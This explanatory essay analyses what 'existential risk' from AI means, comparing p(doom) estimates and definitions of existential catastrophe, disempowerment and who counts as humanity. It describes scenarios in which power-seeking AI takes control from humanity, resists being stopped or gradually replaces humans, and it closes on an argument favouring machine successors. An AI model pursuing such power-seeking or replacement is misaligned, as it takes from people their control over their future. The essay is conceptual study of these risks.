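# Who is at risk in "existential risk" from AI: whose survival counts and what counts as a catastrophe

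## The parts of a claim about existential risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or some other loss from which humanity never recovers. Researchers, executives and journalists usually express it as a single probability, informally called p(doom), but people who quote the same figure often have different events in mind.

Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. In September 2026 he wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). MyJoyOnline reported that he rated the risk from existing models "low". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance of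 a different event, in which AI systems with the wrong objectives permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070. He first put it at about 5 per cent, then raised it above 10 per cent in May 2022. This event could happen without anyone dying, and Carlsmith noted that such systems might gain power largely by peaceful means, for example by supplying valuable goods and services.

Suppose that in 2060 people live comfortably under machines they can never overrule. Carlsmith's event would then have happened, but Hubinger's would not. If power-seeking machines kill everyone in 2032, both will have happened. Carlsmith's argument covers only AI systems that seek power themselves, so it excludes a pandemic that terrorists design with an AI model's help. Hubinger's sentence does not specify whether such a pandemic counts.

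The length of the period also matters. A 10 per cent chance over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1 per cent a year, while 10 per cent over the 48 years from 2022 to 2070 is about 0.2 per cent a year. At the higher annual rate, the chance over 48 years would be about 40 per cent. These annual rates are only a rough guide, because neither man claimed an even spread and both gave minimum figures.

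Carlsmith reached his estimate by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. One premise is the forecast that power-seeking AI will permanently disempower nearly everyone. Another is the judgement that such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also separates these two steps. A reader can accept the forecast and reject the judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that the premises up to and including the forecast have a combined probability of 12 per cent. Someone certain of the judgement would then put the probability of existential catastrophe at 12 per cent, while someone who gives the judgement even odds would put it at 6 per cent, even though they agree about what the AI will do.

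### What "doom" covers

Axios' September 2026 explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* says that "doom" is "in the eye of the beholder". Some people mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The explainer still lists estimates of the probability of doom side by side: 99.99 per cent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

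Lists of such estimates invite false comparisons. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives a figure of 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, close to one of 25 per cent from Amodei. Hinton was estimating the chance of human extinction, while Amodei was estimating the chance of things going "really, really badly", which presumably includes extinction and many other outcomes. Amodei could therefore think extinction less likely than Hinton does and still give the higher number. Hinton has also called all such estimates wild guesses. Better evidence might narrow the guesses, but only a definition of the outcome can settle what they are about.

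Isaac King argued in *stop talking about p doom* that people who don't specify which event they mean end up talking past each other, because the point in dispute changes with the event. In *quick polls on agi doom*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, about 80 per cent of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. Even fewer people gave probabilities, and the median was 15 per cent for a mass loss of life and also 15 per cent for disempowerment. Someone who held both of those views would report a p(doom) of 15 per cent if only deaths counted, but between 15 and 30 per cent if disempowerment counted too, depending on how far the two events overlap. This possible doubling does not depend on the sample size, though 21 volunteers are no guide to wider opinion.

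### The basic terms

*Human extinction* is the death of all members of Homo sapiens, though some surveys also count cases where a few thousand people survive as extinction. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had, and *existential risk* is the risk of such a catastrophe. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord gave the best-known definitions, which differ in wording.

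*Global catastrophic risk* is the risk of very great harm worldwide, from which recovery may be possible. There is no agreed lower limit on the harm. Jehn, Engler and colleagues report in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* that the term is commonly defined as the risk that a significant fraction of all humans die or that well-being falls significantly across the world.

*Disempowerment* is people's permanent loss of control over their collective future, whether or not anyone dies. Carlsmith compared it to the position of chimpanzees today, which are powerless even though no single human or institution rules the world. Because the loss is permanent, disempowerment differs from a coup or an occupation that a later generation might undo.

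The terms overlap in ordinary speech. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. He warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and added that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The loss of control is disempowerment, while the deaths of most people would be a global catastrophe that, as worded, leaves survivors. Semafor used "human extinction" for the whole subject in its headline.

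Jehn and colleagues trace ideas about existential and global catastrophic risk to the first nuclear weapons, the warnings of atomic scientists and the mass anti-nuclear movements that followed the Second World War. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a 2008 volume he edited with Milan Ćirković brought "global catastrophic risk" into use. Research under the two labels grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Jehn and colleagues had to discard groups of papers that used "existential risk" for unrelated things, such as a patient's illness.

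### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

On the day of Hubinger's post, his colleague Samuel Marks wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found the phrase grimly funny and wanted to know which outcomes are similarly bad.

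Marks's wording has precedent in the usual definition of existential risk, which, as Jehn and colleagues give it, includes extinction and catastrophes "judged to be of a similar magnitude", such as a permanent global collapse or a long-lasting global dictatorship. Marks may have meant outcomes like these, but they do not answer Benthall's question, because the definition does not specify who judges or by what measure. A global dictatorship might kill few people, so someone who counts deaths will not consider it similar to extinction, though someone who counts what people could otherwise have achieved may.

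Benthall approached the question with a formula from the study of disasters:

R = H × E × V

R is the risk, and H is the hazard, the probability of a harmful event. E is the exposure, the value of whatever the event could harm, and V is the vulnerability, the degree to which the event would harm it. If a town of 100,000 people has a 1 per cent chance each year of a severe earthquake that would kill 2 per cent of them, the risk is 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.02, or 20 expected deaths a year. Stronger buildings would lower the vulnerability, and moving half the residents away would halve the exposure.

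The exposure term covers who is at risk. For extinction within the next decade, Benthall put the maximum exposure at all the human life that would otherwise have followed until the sun burns out. Counting only people now alive gives an exposure of roughly 8 billion. The hazard and vulnerability are the same in both cases, but the risk differs enormously. When Hinton warned in a BBC interview that AI might dominate humanity, and suggested asking a chicken what it is like not to be the apex intelligence, Benthall called this "a different Exposure". In that case, people stand to lose their independence, which a count of lives does not measure.

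Other writers divide risk differently. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) defines exposure as the interface between a hazard and a vulnerability. An earthquake, for example, threatens a fragile city only if the city is in an earthquake zone. The paper also uses exposure to identify whether human society or the natural environment it depends on is directly at risk. An older formula has only two parts. *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) explains that Bostrom and Ćirković based their typology on risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. This formula counts the people at risk only as part of the consequences, but Bostrom separates scope, the size of the group at risk, from intensity, how badly each member suffers.

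Liu and colleagues wanted the longer formula because, they argued, research on existential risk had concentrated on hazards and neglected the weaknesses through which a lesser shock could bring down a society. According to *What could go wrong?*, the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction applied the same three terms in a 2023 report that examined 302 hazards and identified ten with particular potential to escalate into a global or existential catastrophe.

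AI fits the formula less neatly than an earthquake does, because an AI system can seek out vulnerabilities or create new ones. Carlsmith worries about systems that would do this as they actively worked against human efforts to stop them. The terms of the formula then depend on one another, so an analyst cannot estimate each separately and multiply them. The formula is more useful here for sorting the parts of a claim than for computing a number.

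### Six choices

A claim about existential risk rests on more than its exposure term. Every assessment also makes, openly or by default, the following choices.

The *beneficiary* is a being whose death, loss or welfare the assessment counts. Candidates include people alive today, people who might live later, animals and machines. The *kind of loss* may be life, welfare, freedom or future possibilities. The *threshold* is the size of loss at which an outcome counts as a catastrophe, and it need not be a number of deaths. Carlsmith's argument uses a threshold of more than a trillion dollars of damage for high-impact power-seeking, and the disempowerment of nearly everyone as the threshold for the final disaster.

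A calculation of expected deaths can easily leave out *permanence*. A 1 per cent chance of 8 billion deaths and a certainty of 80 million deaths both come to 80 million expected deaths, but only the first could end humanity.

The *period* has two parts, the years in which the catastrophe might begin and the years over which its losses count. Speakers often fail to distinguish them. In Benthall's account of extinction, the event falls within a decade and the losses continue for billions of years. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his limit because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims tested.

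A claim may include a *comparison* between AI and other dangers. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted the posts by Hubinger and Marks, wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom from AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and the one-sentence statement on extinction that many AI researchers and executives signed in 2023 named pandemics and nuclear war. A claim may also compare the world with AI to the world without it. Benthall argued that if an extinction-causing virus is feasible at all, people would eventually design one without AI, so AI only brings the date forward. This argument is weaker if AI brings the date forward by fifty years rather than one, because people could have used the longer period to build defences. Benthall did not specify the length.

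Applied to the two estimates of "more than 10 per cent", the choices come out as follows.

| Choice | Hubinger, 2026 | Carlsmith, 2022 update |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Humans | Humans |
| Kind of loss | Death | Control over the future |
| Threshold | Everyone | Nearly everyone |
| Permanence | Follows from extinction | An explicit condition |
| Period for the event | The next decade | By 2070 |
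| Comparison with other problems | None stated | Explicitly left aside |

### Six outcomes

Six imagined outcomes pull these choices apart. In each of them AI is the cause.

- **A.** All humans die, and machines without any experience carry on.
- **B.** All humans die, and conscious machines live flourishing lives.
- **C.** Ninety-nine per cent of people die, and the rest recover over centuries.
- **D.** Nobody dies, but people permanently lose control of their future.
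- **E.** One people perishes, and the rest of the world continues.
- **F.** A single incident kills 60 people.

A and B have the same human death toll, so anyone who prefers B must be counting something besides human lives. In C about 8 billion people die and about 80 million survive, so judging it means weighing the size of a loss against its permanence. D involves no deaths. In E one people is permanently lost, along with its language and institutions, but humanity as a whole survives. C and F can both be measured in deaths, but their tolls differ by a factor of more than 100 million, and a threshold based on deaths could fall anywhere between them.

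## What is lost: lives, potential or expected value

Of the six outcomes, only A and B leave no humans alive. Whether any of the other four could be an existential catastrophe depends on what the definition measures. The main candidates are humanity's survival, its potential, and the expected value of its future, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

### Extinction only

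The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) like this definition because it is clear and draws a natural line, and they recommend the plain term "extinction risk" wherever it suffices. People with opposite moral views can also agree on whether extinction has happened.

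The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will not support life forever, so this definition has to specify *premature* extinction. She also replaces "the human species" with intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, so that gradual evolution into a new species does not count as a catastrophe.

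A more serious problem is that the definition excludes catastrophes that humanity survives. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and prevents rebellion through mass surveillance. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and no humans survive. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe and the takeover is not, although the takeover did most of the damage. Greaves adds cases in which humanity doesn't go extinct early. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

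### Potential

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined a risk as existential if it could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He excluded a conventional world war or a ten-year Nazi-style empire, which he classed as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. He included "crunches", in which human life continues but humankind can never develop into something beyond its present form.

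*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013), the later paper that most writers now cite, specified the potential as one "for desirable future development". It sorted the catastrophes by their relation to *technological maturity*, meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, or survive but never reach it, which Bostrom called permanent stagnation. It might also reach maturity in a way that realises only a small part of the possible value, or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them.

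Permanent stagnation includes "plateauing", in which progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level. Bostrom did not require people in this scenario to be unhappy. He also wrote that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, since it might prevent a worse one.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He does not list extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Greaves considers the two definitions essentially equivalent. Ord deliberately does not specify how the range of possible futures determines humanity's potential, and Greaves examines three ways to specify it.

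One option is to identify potential with the best future that remains possible. Greaves tests this with a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, though people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential, even though it has lost nearly all chance of reaching that future. In principle, hardly any future becomes strictly impossible, as even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could restore humanity.

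Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. But a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe because nobody expects humanity to follow that course under it, and this definition assumes that humanity would. The remaining option is to weigh the value of each possible future by its probability. Greaves therefore concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value, and that "expected value" is the less confusing term.

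### Expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had reached the same conclusion from a similar case, a dictatorship from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, because people should avoid it for the same reasons as other existential catastrophes. But if people do escape, the loss of potential was not permanent. They therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the dictator's takeover is a catastrophe whatever happens later. If the hope of escape then disappears, that is a second catastrophe. If people escape, the recovery is an "existential eucatastrophe", a very large gain in expected value.

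The definition that Greaves prefers is the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity. An event qualifies if

EV before − EV given the event > α × (EV before − EV given extinction)

where EV is expected value, "extinction" means that humanity dies out at once and painlessly, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α but finds 50 per cent reasonable too. She measures the loss against extinction because a fraction needs a zero point, and scales of value have no natural one.

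Greaves adds the word "permanent" because a brief disaster can also reduce expected value. In her example, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, and then dies. The victims outnumber everyone who could be expected to live after 2200, when life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, yet humanity's later prospects would be intact. She considers the case unrealistic and sees the permanence condition as a way to keep attention on the dangers that concern people in practice.

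### A worked example

Suppose that humanity's future has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 10,000 and a 99 per cent chance of being worth 10, on a scale where immediate extinction is worth 0. The future worth 10 might be a long and contented life on Earth, and the one worth 10,000 a flourishing civilisation across many star systems. The expected value is

0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 10 = 109.9

Now suppose a world government that can never fall takes power and bans space settlement. Nobody dies, and daily life goes on. The large future is now impossible and a future worth 10 is certain, so the expected value of humanity's future falls from 109.9 to 10, a loss of about 91 per cent.

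| Definition | Effect of the event | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | No deaths | No |
| Bostrom | Technology stays permanently far below maturity | Yes |
| Ord, if potential is the best possible future | Potential falls from 10,000 to 10 | Yes |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Expected value falls by 91 per cent | Yes |
| Greaves | Expected value falls permanently by 91 per cent | Yes if α is 50 or 90 per cent, no if it is 95 |

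Many people will find it strange to call the loss of an unlikely but hugely valuable future a catastrophe. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one commenter doubted that it was one, objecting that such a future can dominate the calculation of expected value. Another participant replied that Bostrom had this situation in mind, since a small chance of colonising the galaxy accounts for much of the expected value, but accepted that the remaining future might contain good lives for billions of people.

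This dispute is partly about how to treat small probabilities. Someone who thinks that a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 is worth much less than a guaranteed 100 will judge the loss to be smaller. Greaves allows anyone who rejects expected value as a guide to decisions to use another measure of prospects in her definition.

Measuring a loss as a fraction can also make its size hard to see. Suppose the future was certain to be worth 10,000 units until an earlier takeover reduced it to the gamble in the example. That takeover destroyed 9,890.1 units of value, about 99 times as much as the later loss of 99.9. Both events count as existential catastrophes because each destroyed most of the value left at the time.

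### Before the event or after it

The classification in the table is based on the prospects people had when the event happened. Greaves also considers a definition based on the value actually lost. In the worked example, there was a 99 per cent chance that the future would have been worth 10 even without the new government, in which case humanity lost nothing because of it. Under this definition, the event therefore has only a 1 per cent chance of being an existential catastrophe, and the inhabitants could never find out whether it was one.

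Judging by results also means that helping a stranger across the road could count as an existential catastrophe. The help slightly changes the timing of other people's lives, and so changes who is later born. If one of those people founds a permanent world dictatorship a century later, the help will have caused the loss. Greaves finds this result arguably strange but not clearly wrong. Nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship, so the label would not have given anyone a reason not to help.

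Judging by prospects avoids these results but raises the question of whose probabilities to use. In the worked example, the result depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent chance of the large future. If that chance is only 1 in 10,000, the expected value is about 11 and the event destroys only about 9 per cent of it. The loss exceeds half only when the chance is above about 1 in 1,000. Two people could therefore agree about what every future is worth and what the government will do, and still disagree about whether a catastrophe has occurred. Evidence is unlikely to settle whether the odds of a civilisation across many stars are 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

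Cotton-Barratt and Ord specified objective probabilities. One of them explained in the discussion of the report that they wanted to keep bad news from counting as a catastrophe. If astronomers discover a comet on course for the Earth, people's expectations collapse, even though the comet was already coming. The same author suggested that an objective probability might be something like an average over many hypothetical observers. Another participant replied that averaging subjective guesses could not produce anything objective.

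Greaves prefers *evidential* probabilities, the ones that the available evidence supports. She then needs another way to handle bad news, which can lower expected value without making anything worse. Her example is a dictatorship whose leaders secretly possess AI that makes their rule permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that the public's evidence supports an 80 per cent chance that the resistance wins, for a future worth 1,000, and a 20 per cent chance that it fails, for a future worth 10. The expected value is 802. If people discover the secret and update on it, the expected value drops to 10, so the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe, even though it did not cause the dictatorship's permanence. Greaves instead asks what the discovery would change, a calculation that philosophers call counterfactual imaging. The discovery would not change the regime's strength, so the expected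 value stays at 802. The takeover itself still counts as a catastrophe because it did change the world.

Evidence also grows over time. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took power, the probabilities of 2023 already take this into account, so the takeover makes no difference to expected value calculated from them. Greaves proposes judging a past event by the evidence people had before it happened. She also considers replacing evidence with the chances that a good theory of politics and society would give. President Kennedy used this sense of chance when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. With chances of this kind, an existential catastrophe is a large fall in expected value between two dates, whether or not anyone notices. But economics, psychology and folk wisdom may give different chances, and it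 is unclear which should count.

### Losing control without losing lives

Carlsmith treated the claim that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe as a separate premise, and whether it is true depends on how loss is measured. If only extinction counts, the premise is false. If potential or expected value counts, it depends on what the new rulers do with the future and on whether self-government is part of what makes people's future valuable.

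Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In a *loss of control*, AI systems hold political power over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. In a *loss of autonomy*, the systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. *AI Survival Stories* counts humanity as failing to survive if it suffers extinction, near-extinction or a loss of autonomy over the next few thousand years, and explicitly excludes a loss of control alone. It adds that readers may substitute other definitions, and that a stricter definition of doom gives a lower probability of it.

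In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. This can happen while people remain alive and prosperous. People who choose their own work, friends and homes under machines that nobody can ever overrule have survived by Cappelen and colleagues' standard, but have probably suffered an existential catastrophe by Sienicki and Sienicki's. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this conclusion requires a judgement about which forms of influence matter. Surveys that combine extinction and disempowerment in one question obscure the disagreement between the two standards.

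People could lose power without any machine seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, the institutions can carry on without most people, who then have less leverage over them. Each replacement may be sensible, and a firm or government that refuses to make it may fall behind its competitors. People could keep the right to vote while their votes change very little.

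The argument depends on whether people can reverse the process. People who hand a decision to a machine have not lost control if they can take the decision back, and societies have often regulated or dismantled institutions that stopped serving them. Proponents reply that societies could do this because institutions depended on human labour and consent, and that AI could remove this leverage before most people see the need to use it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that anyone who predicts this outcome has to explain why people would remain unable to recover control, since evidence that dependence is growing does not show that it will be permanent.

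A risk estimate can omit the gradual route by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total probability as follows:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

Suppose a worldwide disaster has a probability of 5 per cent, and humanity would fail to recover from one such disaster in five. The existential risk from disasters is then 1 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance that people permanently lose control without any disaster, the total existential risk is 4 per cent, and an analyst who looks only at disasters misses three quarters of it.

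### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls these two patterns decisive and accumulative risk. A *decisive* catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* one grows out of many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and the erosion of economic and political institutions. These harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

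The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk is about how a catastrophe happens, and it leaves open what people lose. A decisive AI takeover could kill everyone or nobody. Kasirzadeh's accumulative route ends in collapse, while the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could end in a rich and orderly world that people do not govern.

Gradual losses are a problem for any definition of existential catastrophe as an *event*. Suppose that a society takes 100 steps, each of which destroys 3 per cent of the remaining expected value. No step comes near a threshold of 50 per cent, let alone 90, so none is an existential catastrophe. But together they leave only 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, of the original value. One could call the whole decline a single event, but people living through it would not know that it had begun. Greaves's comparison between two dates handles this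 case better, as long as the dates are far enough apart. A regulator who assesses AI products one at a time could run into the same problem and approve all 100 steps.

### The objection to "potential"

Critics of the broader definitions say these definitions assume a particular picture of a good future. According to Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, most people take "existential risk" to mean the death of everyone, but the usual technical definition includes the failure of a plan to colonise the universe and fill it with enormous numbers of digital people. The essay calls this plan a narrow, Western vision that ignores how other cultures imagine the future, and concludes that people should worry about extinction but not lost "potential".

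Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, strongly favours ethics that adds up welfare across all future lives, but still thinks the term "existential catastrophe" prejudges what counts as a catastrophe. Under the usual definition, a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies has suffered an existential catastrophe, though nobody alive would recognise it as one. Even the peaceful spread of a different ethical view could count if it led people to stay on Earth.

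The charge is largely correct about Bostrom's 2013 paper. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives without ever reaching technological maturity, and Bostrom noted that he had defined this class in purely descriptive terms. A contented society that never reaches maturity therefore belongs to it, whether or not its people are missing something worth having. Bostrom's remark that an existential catastrophe need not be bad makes this consistent, but it also weakens the case for treating every existential catastrophe as something to prevent.

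The definitions based on expected value have a better answer, because they leave open what counts as valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord take value to be whatever we care about and want in the world. In the worked example where an enthusiast gives a future of settling the stars a value of 10,000, someone who sees little merit in it can give it 12. The expected value is then 10.02, and the government that forbids space travel destroys about 0.2 per cent of it, which for this person is nowhere near an existential catastrophe.

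A drawback is that people with different values will have different lists of existential catastrophes. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* noted that, for Christians, proof that Christianity was a hoax could be an existential catastrophe. An author confirmed that the paper's notion of value was "deliberately subjective". A government that wants to reduce existential risk on everyone's behalf would therefore have to decide whose list to use, or look for outcomes that appear on nearly all of them.

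Bostrom argues in defence that people today may be badly wrong about what is worth wanting, so they should preserve the ability to learn more and change direction. By this argument, a contented and unambitious world is a catastrophe only if its people can no longer choose otherwise. This is a good reason to avoid irreversible decisions, even for people who don't care about space. But it doesn't fully support Bostrom's conclusion. He wants humanity to reach a state with far greater intelligence, technology and physical resources, and a society might keep its options open with much less. The argument also doesn't explain why it would be a disaster for people who understood the alternatives to freely give them up.

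Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone would end the argument about ideals, but it would seriously limit the concept by excluding a permanent world tyranny, which people can find horrifying without wanting a galactic civilisation. Greaves notes that even people who doubt that human extinction would be bad are likely to want a word for outcomes of this kind. An agency that worked only on preventing extinction might also accept a surveillance state in exchange for safety, because it would not count the loss of freedom.

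One compromise is to name the feared outcomes in descriptive terms and list them separately, as Sienicki and Sienicki do with extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Readers can then accept some items and reject others. The list excludes a society that stops advancing but remains content, unless its people have also lost their say over the future. This fits most people's sense of catastrophe better than a definition based on technological maturity does.

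### Verdicts on outcomes C and D

In outcome C, 99 per cent of people die and humanity recovers over a few centuries. This is a global catastrophe, but not extinction. Because humanity recovers, outcome C does not permanently destroy its potential, so it is not an existential catastrophe as Bostrom and Ord define it. Cappelen and colleagues reserve "near-extinction" for a population that stays drastically reduced over thousands of years, so outcome C is not near-extinction either.

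Expected value gives a less settled answer, because the survivors cannot know that they will recover. If their evidence supports a 90 per cent chance of recovery, they have lost perhaps a tenth of the future's expected value, in addition to the people who died. If it supports only a 30 per cent chance, and failure would leave almost nothing of value, they have lost about 70 per cent. In the second case, the disaster is an existential catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, and the later recovery is a eucatastrophe. People discussing their report argued over a possible real example, the prehistoric eruption of the Toba supervolcano, which one of them said had left about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans. Humanity kept its future, but judged at the time, it may have been close to losing everything.

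In outcome D, nobody dies but people permanently lose control of their future. This is not a catastrophe if only extinction counts. Under Cappelen and colleagues' definition, whether it is a catastrophe depends on how far the machines' control reaches into personal life. Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, it depends on whether the loss of control ruins humanity's potential.

If the loss is measured in expected value, whether D is an existential catastrophe depends on how the machines are likely to rule. Suppose that a future under human control has an expected value of 100. If the machines are certain to produce a future worth 80, the loss is 20 per cent, which is too small to count. If there is a 30 per cent chance of that future and a 70 per cent chance of one worth 5, the expected value is 27.5. The loss is then 72.5 per cent, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent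 but not if it is 90 per cent. Someone who values any future that people do not govern at 5 or less, however comfortable it is, will call D an existential catastrophe at either level.

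## Whether "humanity" includes descendants, machines and animals

Suppose an AI system kills every human being and then builds a civilisation that prospers for a billion years. Bostrom defined existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and this AI is intelligent and originated on Earth. If it also counts as life, then such life has not gone extinct in his sense. The killing could still be an existential catastrophe if it ruined the potential for desirable development, but that depends on what the AI goes on to do.

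Bostrom chose the wide phrase because he thought the boundary of a biological species need not match what people have reason to value, a reason the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns quotes in *‘Humanity’*. He was thinking of people who evolve, or alter themselves with technology, until they are no longer Homo sapiens. Ord went further in *The Precipice*, writing that if people create new kinds of moral agents, "the term 'humanity' in my definition should be taken to include them". He focused on humans because they are the only beings that we know of that respond to moral reasons.

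Ord's clause excludes an AI that pursues its goal with no moral understanding, but it doesn't clearly exclude one that understands the case against killing everyone and kills them anyway, since human murderers are moral agents too.

Greaves's definition also allows for gradual evolution into a new species. She writes that replacement by AI "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", provided that the AI has the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. She adds in a footnote that even replacement by an AI that feels nothing need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI goes on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

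### Organisms or minds

Bostrom, Ord and Greaves all decide who belongs to humanity by asking what is valuable. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Andrea Sauchelli instead asks what kind of thing we are. People care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is their own survival, so Sauchelli assumes that "humanity", "we" and "us" refer to the same beings.

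According to *animalism*, each of us is a biological organism of the species Homo sapiens, while according to the *psychological approach*, each of us is a mind or self. The two views differ on whether a person still exists when machines keep their body alive after all memory and experience are permanently lost, because the organism still exists but the mind does not. They also differ on brain transplants. Many people think that if a surgeon moved their brain into another body, and their mind went with it, they would wake up in the new body. This suggests that they identify with their minds.

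Sauchelli then looks for a definition of "us" that includes our descendants and excludes a dangerous AI. Suppose environmental damage causes all our successors to evolve into a new species that still speaks some of our languages, appreciates our art and improves on our technology. Many people would not call this extinction. Sauchelli therefore defines a property, H, which a being has if it belongs to Homo sapiens or is a biological organism with the right relation to Homo sapiens. That relation might be ancestry plus the ability to understand and continue human culture. The evolved descendants have H and an AI running on silicon chips lacks it, so H seems to meet both requirements.

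Some transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, believe that they could survive as *uploads*, minds run by a computer that has copied the workings of a brain. If everyone uploaded, nobody would have H, so a definition based on H would class the event as our extinction, while these transhumanists would say that everyone had survived. They have to give up either that definition or their belief about uploading.

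Animalists can adopt H by saying that each of us is an organism of some suitably related species. But suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing their bodies with artificial parts, until just the upper parts of their brains remain. They keep their memories and plans, but an animalist has to say that the original organisms no longer exist and that humanity has gone extinct. Sauchelli suspects that many researchers on existential risk would disagree, and concludes that the psychological approach fits their intuitions better. Researchers with those intuitions should then stop describing AI as a threat to us as members of *Homo sapiens*.

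The psychological approach also adds to the list of dangers. If our survival depends on continuity of memory, an event that wiped everyone's memories would be an existential catastrophe, even if it left everyone physically unharmed.

### When an AI could be one of us

Under animalism, an AI without a biological body can't be one of us, however kind or clever it is. Any takeover that ends Homo sapiens and its biological descendants is therefore an existential catastrophe for us.

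Under the psychological approach, whether an AI could be one of us depends on what minds require. If consciousness requires living tissue, the AI systems that worry researchers don't qualify, because they have none. According to *functionalism*, mental states depend on what a system does and not on its material. If that is true, an AI with consciousness and the right continuity of memories, intentions and character could be one of us. Sauchelli allows that such systems might be our exceptionally gifted brethren. If only they remained on Earth, how to judge that outcome would depend largely on why the humans had gone. For example, the machines might have tried and failed to save them from an environmental disaster.

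Functionalism offers no obvious grounds for excluding an AI from humanity because it is dangerous. Dangerous humans are still human, and a conscious machine that commits mass murder would be part of humanity for the same reason that a human tyrant is. Researchers who want to call its takeover an existential catastrophe would have to appeal to its actions rather than its nature.

Even if functionalism is true, newly built AIs could continue humanity without continuing any individual human's life. A new AI shares no memories or plans with anyone who lived before it, so it resembles a newborn child more than an upload. A baby born after a massacre is one of us, but its birth doesn't mean that any of the victims survived.

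### The case for machine successors

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that people should eventually bring about their own extinction. He assumes that they will be able to build minds with every morally relevant feature of human ones, including consciousness, love and the capacity for happiness, and that they could leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.

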